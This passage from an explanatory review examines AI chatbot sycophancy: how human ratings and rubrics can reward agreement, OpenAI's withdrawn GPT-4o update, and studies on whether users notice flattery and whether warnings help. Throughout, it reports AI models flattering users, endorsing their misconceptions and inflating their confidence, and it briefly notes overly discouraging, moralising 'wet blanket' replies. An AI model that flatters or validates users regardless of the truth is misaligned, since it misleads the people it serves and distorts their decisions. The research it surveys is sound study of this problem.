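If people choose flattering replies slightly more often, the reward model will learn to score flattery slightly higher. The third step can then turn this slight preference into a strong tendency to flatter. Suppose people choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time. A language model that always produced the higher-scoring reply would flatter its users 100% of the time. Real training doesn't go this far, and replies differ in many other ways, but a small bias in ratings could still have a large effect.

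Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave the best-known early evidence of sycophancy in AI assistants. They asked five assistants of that time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for feedback on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. The assistants gave more positive feedback on the same text when the user claimed to have written it or to like it. This is close to flattery, because the extra praise had nothing to do with the work.

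To find out whether ratings encourage this behaviour, they analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset that Anthropic used for training. GPT-4 labelled how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used these labels to predict which reply people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the best predictors. However, no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also preferred truthful replies.

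The researchers then examined the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They tested it on 266 misconceptions, comparing replies that agreed with the user to replies that corrected the user. The model scored the agreeing reply higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time, though the agreeing replies were the most persuasive of thousands of attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

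Human raters also usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look up the facts, so when they chose the agreeing reply, they had probably been misled by a convincing argument rather than pleased by a compliment. This cause of sycophancy differs from the one in the flattery experiments, and better-informed raters might largely remove it.

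Training had mixed effects on sycophancy. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, the model's feedback became more biased towards what users liked, and it repeated their mistakes more often. But when Sharma and colleagues used the preference model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

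### How strongly do people's choices favour agreement?

More recent evidence suggests that people's ratings do favor agreeable replies, but only slightly on average. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used a language model to grade how far replies in three datasets agreed with the user. They then took the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the percentage in which people preferred the less agreeable one.

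The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. In all three, the two replies most often agreed with the user equally. People also often preferred agreement when the user was right. For accurate factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both Anthropic's dataset and Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement.

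These results weaken the case that users' ratings teach models to flatter, but perhaps not by much. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter, they preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. Chatbot Arena is the only one of the three datasets in which ordinary users judge replies to their own messages, so it most resembles rating a chatbot at home. In Anthropic's dataset, paid workers imagined that they had written the requests, and the gap for such claims was only 3.4 points. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. The researchers didn't train any models on these choices, so we don't know how much sycophancy a gap of 9 or 23 points would produce.

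Training might also teach models to flatter without any human ratings. Developers increasingly have a language model score replies against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write rubrics for admirable qualities such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

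The researchers then trained a small model on rubrics for 20 such qualities, and on opposite rubrics that rewarded the reverse. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations when trained on the original rubrics and 36.9% when trained on the opposite ones. The difference is small, but it appeared for all 20 qualities and grew throughout the training. The researchers had picked qualities that were likely to have this effect, and 20 qualities picked at random gave no consistent result. The experiment therefore shows only that rubrics can make a model more sycophantic.

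Even after training, information about the user can affect how readily a chatbot agrees. Putting a one-paragraph description of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else had little effect, so the models were apparently adapting to the particular user.

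All of these results are about agreement and validation. Researchers could test praise by taking replies with the same content, adding a compliment to half of them, and asking two groups to choose between them: the people whose work the replies discuss, and outsiders. They could then train one model on each group's choices and count the compliments each model gives.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

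The clearest real case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes the updated chatbot as uncritically praising almost any idea, however impractical or harmful.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's detailed account of an update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI's training combines several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct and whether users like them. The update added a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company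 had focused too much on short-term feedback.

ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are more relevant to flattery than paid raters' choices, because users are rating what ChatGPT said to them. If they enjoy hearing good things about themselves, as the self-enhancement explanation suggests, their ratings will partly reflect that enjoyment.

Still, OpenAI's account doesn't prove that users' ratings made ChatGPT more flattering. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent information, and OpenAI says only that each change "may have played a part". To know how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings mattered, we would need a comparison of models trained with and without them, which OpenAI didn't publish.

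Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none specifically flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company released the update based on the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

It's not obvious why a model that pleased its test users annoyed so many people within days. Perhaps the praise was pleasant at first and soon became tiresome. The averages may also have hidden a minority who hated it, or the test users may have liked the update for its other improvements. Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people didn't prefer a more sycophantic chatbot makes the last explanation fairly plausible.

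### How do users react when chatbots flatter less?

Making a chatbot less flattering can also annoy people. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold, and OpenAI soon gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again.

This is only weak evidence that people want to be flattered. The two models differed in many ways, and some users had grown attached to the old one's manner. Some may have missed its warmth, which a chatbot can offer without flattery. People who were happy with the change also had less reason to post about it.

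TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports the opposite complaint from other users, some of whom think ChatGPT flatters people as much as ever. The reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise, but they were too few and informal to settle the matter. Since users complain in both directions, no single level of praise will suit everyone.

### What do developers say about their newest models?

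Developers usually claim that their new models are less sycophantic, but they publish few figures that outsiders could check. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the report released with the model, Anthropic says that sycophancy is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, have become slightly more common. We would expect this trade-off if the training made the model more negative in general rather than better at telling good work from bad.

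Anthropic has also said that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than the older Claude Opus 4.1 on tests of sycophancy and of encouraging users' delusions. That is a big improvement, but we can't tell from a relative figure how often users still encounter the problem. These scores may also have little to do with compliments. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite their earlier finding that praise and agreement are separable inside language models, so a developer could reduce one without reducing the other.

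In its latest change, on 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter answers with less flattering language. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, the update should remove openings such as "Excellent question!" Plus and Pro subscribers see the new version only after using up their message quota with the main model.

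The updated model made more factual errors than the previous version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), which cites OpenAI's addendum to the model's system card. Scores also fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 on a set of health questions and from 51.7 to 48.7 on a mental health test.

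These results don't show that removing flattery makes a model less accurate, because OpenAI also shortened the answers, by about 12% on the health questions, and may have changed other things too. We also can't tell how much the flattery fell because, as Infobae notes, OpenAI published no example conversations or comparative results on this.

Some independent evidence suggests instead that sycophancy has got worse. Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes a Stanford study of how language models' known weaknesses have changed over the years. Nearly half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references. But three weaknesses got worse, including the tendency to go along with the user. This doesn't necessarily contradict the developers, because a model can be less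 sycophantic than the one before it but more sycophantic than those of several years ago. The Stanford researchers and the developers may also be measuring different behaviour.

### Do companies keep flattery because it brings users back?

The evidence about ratings shows how a company could end up with a flattering chatbot by accident. Some critics go further and claim that companies keep the flattery on purpose because it holds people's attention. On 14 October 2026, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI. According to Tom's Guide, she accuses the company of concealing features that make ChatGPT extraordinarily compliant and sycophantic, to keep people, including minors, on the platform for as long as possible. No court has yet tested the allegation.

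Users' preferences may push models toward flattery even if nobody at the company intends it. OpenAI says it considers usage patterns as well as ratings when it tests a new model on a small group of users, so a model that people use more has a better chance of release. In 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update because users seemed to like it, despite its testers' doubts.

But the company withdrew the update within days and has since reduced flattery for free users, who are presumably most of its audience. We would not expect this from a company determined to keep flattery no matter what, although bad publicity and the cost of long answers could also explain it. The commercial incentive to flatter may also be weaker than critics assume if people don't want more sycophancy than ordinary chatbots already provide.

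Du and colleagues argue that sycophancy started as a by-product of training and design. They may well be right, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because a company can discover that a by-product is profitable and decide to keep it. Showing that this had happened would require evidence about the decision itself, such as internal documents showing that staff rejected a less flattering version because it lost users.

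## Can people tell when a chatbot is flattering them?

People can usually recognise a flattering chatbot when a researcher asks them about it. They are much worse at noticing the flattery on their own while working on a task, and there is little evidence that noticing it protects their judgment.

At least three abilities are involved: noticing praise, judging whether it is excessive, and correcting for its influence. Suppose a student tells a chatbot that she wants to drop out and open a café. It calls her plan bold and well thought out, then gives five reasons why the café could succeed. She may notice the compliment and judge it excessive, since she only thought of the plan that morning. To correct for its influence, she would have to work out how much more confident the conversation has made her and lower her confidence by that amount. She could easily manage the first two and fail at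 the third, because the five reasons would still be on her mind.

The second ability is hard to test because people disagree about how much praise is too much. Even the teachers and researchers who judged chatbot replies for Vennemeyer and colleagues agreed with each other only moderately.

### Targets and observers

In *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), the social psychologist Roos Vonk studied why people who are flattered like the flatterer more than observers do. She argues that people want to believe good things about themselves, which gives them a reason to think the flatterer is sincere. Observers don't have that reason, so they are freer to question the flatterer's motives.

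This difference doesn't show that observers are right. Someone who worked on a report for a month may know she deserves a compliment on it, while a colleague who overhears the compliment may be too suspicious. But if much of the gap exists because people want to believe compliments they receive, telling them more about the flatterer may not close it. The same would apply to chatbot users, who are always the target.

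### Noticing flattery with and without a prompt

In the experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, participants recognised sycophancy very well when researchers asked them about it directly. They rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones on overall sycophancy. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would be higher than one of a less sycophantic chatbot about 95% of the time. The ratings differed much less on excitement (0.46 standard deviations) than on uncritical agreement (2.17), so participants were apparently not just reacting to an excited tone.

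People found it harder to tell the two kinds of chatbot apart in personal conversations than in moral ones. The gap in uncritical agreement was 1.53 points for personal conversations and 1.97 for moral ones, mainly because the less sycophantic chatbots seemed more agreeable in personal conversations. This may be because ordinary sympathy can look like agreement.

However, a questionnaire about uncritical agreement tells people what to look for. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice such agreement without that prompt. They had 24 students who were new to machine learning fix two faulty programs with help from two chatbots. One chatbot endorsed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. The researchers kept the chatbots similar in other ways, so the study tested whether students noticed agreement rather than compliments.

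Afterwards, the researchers asked the students to describe any differences between the chatbots. Only seven mentioned something related to sycophancy, such as reinforcing their ideas or offering few alternatives. Another five noticed other differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and twelve noticed none. So 71% missed the sycophancy, though with so few students the true figure could be between about 50% and 85%.

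The students also rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. Yet unhelpful over-reliance accounted for 47.4% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the less sycophantic one. The students did notice some difference, since they thought the less sycophantic chatbot gave them more alternative ideas and improved their work more.

Many of those who noticed a difference in the help they received blamed themselves. One thought he had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because he had asked it uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because he hadn't asked open-ended questions. These explanations are reasonable, because a chatbot's answers do depend on the questions. They also make sycophancy hard to detect, since a user with only one conversation can't see how the chatbot would have answered someone with the opposite opinion.

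Knowing about sycophancy in general didn't help much either. Twelve students described real chatbots that had contradicted themselves to agree with users, but eight of these students failed to identify sycophancy in the experiment. Students who noticed it didn't necessarily correct for it. One who observed that the chatbot "just said my thoughts are right" had fallen into a pattern of over-relying on the chatbot.

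People may be better at noticing flattery in everyday life. The students spent only about 15 minutes with each chatbot, and the task was difficult enough to take up most of their attention. Lee's trivia players also did not become suspicious of a flattering computer when they had a second task to do. But people often use chatbots because they are busy with something difficult.

### Why an agreeable chatbot seems unbiased

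People may also notice that a chatbot agrees with them and take this as a sign of its good judgment. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on political conversations with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. There were four groups:

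- **Sycophantic.** The chatbot had instructions to validate and affirm the participant's view on gun control.
- **Disagreeable.** The chatbot had instructions to question that view and open the participant up to other perspectives.
- **Unprompted.** The chatbot discussed gun control without special instructions.
- **Control.** The chatbot talked about owning cats and dogs.

Participants rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the conversation. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The researchers kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans roughly equal in each experiment, so the results don't depend on a chatbot favouring one party.

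The sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones did the opposite. People also consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to interact with them. Talking to the sycophantic chatbots inflated participants' belief that they were better than average in intelligence, empathy and other desirable traits. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such inflation in their three-week study of personal advice, so the effect may be temporary or depend on the topic.

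The finding about bias is easy to understand from the user's point of view. If you think gun control obviously saves lives, a chatbot that lists reasons for gun control seems to be describing the facts, while one that keeps raising objections seems biased. Participants were right about the disagreeable chatbot, which was instructed to argue against their views, but they failed to see that the sycophantic chatbot was also one-sided.

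Similarly, one of Bo and colleagues' students believed that his model wasn't overfitting, or learning the quirks of its training data too closely. The less sycophantic chatbot told him that it was. He ignored this and later gave the chatbot a low reliability rating because he still thought it was wrong.

The experiments show that people misjudged the chatbots' objectivity, but not that they failed to notice the flattery. A participant could think "it was very nice about my opinion" and still rate the chatbot as unbiased because it seemed to give a fair account of gun control.

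### Which part of sycophancy persuades people?

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated two things that sycophantic chatbots usually do together. Some sycophantic chatbots gave participants facts that supported their views, while others only validated those views. The researchers divided the disagreeable chatbots in the same way. The experiment used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

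One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on people's attitudes and certainty, and validation accounted for most of the effect on their enjoyment. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a chatbot's arguments affect people's judgments more than its tone does.

So compliments, the part of sycophancy that people are most likely to notice, did little to persuade them. Someone who decides to ignore every compliment will enjoy the conversation less, but she will still have heard five reasons for her view and none against it. To correct for that, she would need to know which arguments the chatbot left out. She can't see them on the screen, and if she already knew them, she might not have needed its help.

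The two parts might still work together over a longer period, if validation makes people return to a chatbot and they hear more one-sided facts as a result. The experiments were too brief to test this.

### How agreement raises confidence without flattery

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that agreeable evidence from a chatbot could make even a perfectly rational user overconfident if she assumes the chatbot chose its examples without regard to what she believes.

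Batista and Griffiths illustrate this with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason invented in 1960. A player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and tries to work out the rule behind them. In their version, the rule is that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two".

Suppose the numbers are all different and go no higher than 20. There are 720 ways to arrange three even numbers, but only eight of them go up by two. If the player next sees 8-10-12, this has a probability of 1/8 under the narrow rule and 1/720 under the broad one. She should therefore multiply the odds of the narrow rule by:

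(1/8) / (1/720) = 90

If she gave the narrow rule a 10% chance before, she should now give it a 91% chance. But if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because it fitted her guess, she would have seen a sequence like this whichever rule was true. The correct multiplier is then 1, and her estimate should stay at 10%.

Batista and Griffiths show that if many users go through this process, the proportion who favour each hypothesis stays the same on average, so the group gets no closer to the truth. But each user becomes surer of whatever she guessed. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a related model in which the user responds to each validation with a bolder version of her idea, which the chatbot then validates.

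To test their prediction, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play the game with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, participants made a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and then saw another sequence from the chatbot. One version of the chatbot had instructions to pick sequences that fitted the participant's guess, and another to pick sequences that contradicted it. A third took sequences of even numbers from a random list. A fourth had no instructions about choosing sequences, and a fifth had instructions to praise the participant's thinking enthusiastically.

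Among participants shown random sequences, 29.5% discovered the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used the ordinary chatbot and 8.4% of those who used a chatbot that confirmed their guesses. Confidence rose by 5.4 points with the ordinary chatbot and 9.5 points with the confirming one. It fell by 56.8 points with random sequences, as people saw their guesses fail and most realized they hadn't found the rule.

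Participants who used the enthusiastic chatbot discovered the rule 11.8% of the time. They did no worse than those who used the ordinary one, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. This suggests that praise wasn't what kept people from finding the rule.

The similarity between the ordinary and confirming chatbots is less certain than Batista and Griffiths suggest. They report statistically equivalent discovery rates, but their margin for equivalence was 11.9 percentage points, so even a rate of nearly 18% would have fallen within it. The average increase in confidence with the ordinary chatbot was also small. People have weaker opinions about number sequences than about politics or their own marriages, so the effects may differ in size on those topics.

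### Do warning labels help?

An obvious remedy is to tell people that the chatbot is sycophantic. Legislative proposals in the United States have included warning labels for chatbots. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested three such labels with 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026).

All participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw no label, while the others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The mildest said only that the chatbot was AI. The second warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third added that this had harmed people's social relationships and well-being.

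The mildest banner had no detectable effect, which fits the earlier finding that labelling a reply as AI-generated didn't reduce its influence. The two explicit warnings each slightly lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity, by 0.11 standard deviations, and moral trust in it, by 0.16 to 0.18. Participants who saw them also said they were somewhat less likely to use the chatbot again, but they felt just as understood and cared for as people who saw no warning.

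The warnings did not significantly change how right people felt they were, with estimated reductions of 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. Willingness to repair the relationship also barely changed.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people perceive sycophantic AI but not how much it influences them. That is probably too strong, because the warnings reduced perceived objectivity hardly more than they reduced people's sense of being right. Each estimate is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, so the two effects may not differ.

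The researchers had also decided in advance to rule out a meaningful benefit only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For feeling in the right, the intervals for the two explicit warnings reached 0.19 and 0.20, so they could not rule one out. A warning might therefore remove anywhere from almost none to a third of the gap of about 0.6 between the sycophantic and disapproving chatbots in the earlier live-chat experiment. The evidence against a benefit is stronger for willingness to repair, where the interval for the strongest warning reached only 0.09.

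The explicit warnings made people slightly better at recognizing that the chatbot wasn't objective, but the study gives no good evidence that the warnings improved their judgment. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite work by Marvel and Ju in which warnings did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused in political discussions.

One possible reason is that people accept that flattery influences others but doubt that it influences them. If so, a more personal warning might work better, such as a banner showing a user that the chatbot had sided with her in all of her last 12 disagreements with other people.

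### Does teaching people about AI help?

Teaching people about AI has had mixed results, and the studies tested different things. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short message telling people that AI models may have motives to persuade or manipulate them reduced political persuasion by about half. The message didn't significantly reduce their trust in generative AI in general.

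This is encouraging, but resisting persuasion is different from resisting flattery. Someone who learns that a chatbot may be trying to change her mind can protect herself by keeping her opinion. That doesn't work against a sycophantic chatbot, which encourages her to keep it. The message may have worked partly because it gave people a motive to look for, and people seldom see a motive behind a machine's compliments.

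We also can't tell whether the message made people better judges of arguments or just more resistant to all of them, including good ones. The researchers say future work should look for ways to make people more discerning rather than more sceptical in general.

In a study that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, Puppart and Aru found that a short lesson about AI didn't reduce over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. The literacy message did reduce one kind of influence, but neither result shows whether people get better at detecting flattery.

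### Can users get less flattering answers?

Users can try to prevent flattery by hiding which answer they want. In work for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that models were more sycophantic when a message began "I believe" than when it attributed the same belief to someone else. Sycophancy also increased when the user sounded more certain. It was highest for "I am convinced", lower for "I believe", and lowest for a plain statement.

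Asking in the third person therefore changes the chatbot's answer, but it doesn't help people detect flattery. The institute tested only what the models wrote, so we don't know how much this way of asking improves users' judgment. It probably helps when the user can describe the situation fairly, but a woman who writes that "a friend" had to exclude her selfish sister from a party has still given the chatbot only one side of the story.

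A second opinion could expose flattery and supply the missing arguments. It is less useful if it comes from another chatbot and the user's messages reveal what they want to hear. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies, which were on average about as sycophantic as the one they had used. If two such chatbots both support a plan, the second adds less evidence than it seems to.

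Users would do better to withhold their opinion from the second chatbot, or to give it the opposite opinion. Batista and Griffiths remark that a user is likely to get an affirming answer whether they ask if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. A user who saw both answers would easily notice the problem.

None of these experiments directly tested whether a second opinion protects people from flattery. The closest evidence is that people found Wason's rule five times as often when the chatbot ignored their guesses. Their judgment improved because they saw better evidence, without being taught to detect sycophancy.

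### When do users notice and discount flattery?

Some users learn to detect flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* analysed discussions from the second half of 2025 in a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. The researchers used search terms related to sycophancy to collect 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments. People who post about flattery have already noticed it, so these discussions can show how users detect it but not how many do.

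Many users had learned to recognise stock phrases, such as an opening that calls the question excellent. Others compared ChatGPT's answer with those of other chatbots, search engines or books. Some noticed that it reversed its position when they rephrased a question. These methods require using the chatbot repeatedly or comparing answers, which most participants in short experiments can't do.

Knowing the subject also helps people recognize flattery. Some users tested ChatGPT on work whose quality they already knew. A student in Bo and colleagues' study said that wrong answers are easy to spot in a field you know well, but that he couldn't spot them during the experiment. So the people who most need honest feedback are often the least able to judge whether they are getting it.

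Noticing flattery can make people more careful. Another of Bo and colleagues' students said that agreement made him take a chatbot's answers "with a grain of salt". But he also blamed his poor results with the sycophantic chatbot on his own uninformed questions. Sun and Wang's results suggest that flattery may be easier to notice when the chatbot obviously changes its position to match the user's.

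On Reddit, about 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. Other users skipped the compliments and read the rest of the answer. Skipping them saves time and may reduce the pleasure of being praised, but Rathje and colleagues' third experiment suggests that most of the influence remains. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that chatbots' effect on people's choices did not differ significantly between those who named sycophancy or flattery as a major drawback of AI and those who didn't.

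A better approach may be to test the chatbot with deliberately bad ideas. One Reddit user did this with ideas for his start-up and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Suppose someone submits five very different plans that she knows are weak. A chatbot that praised only half of all weak plans would praise all five about 3% of the time. If the chatbot praises all five, she has good reason to think its praise for her real plan means very little, even if she can't tell how much that praise has already influenced her.
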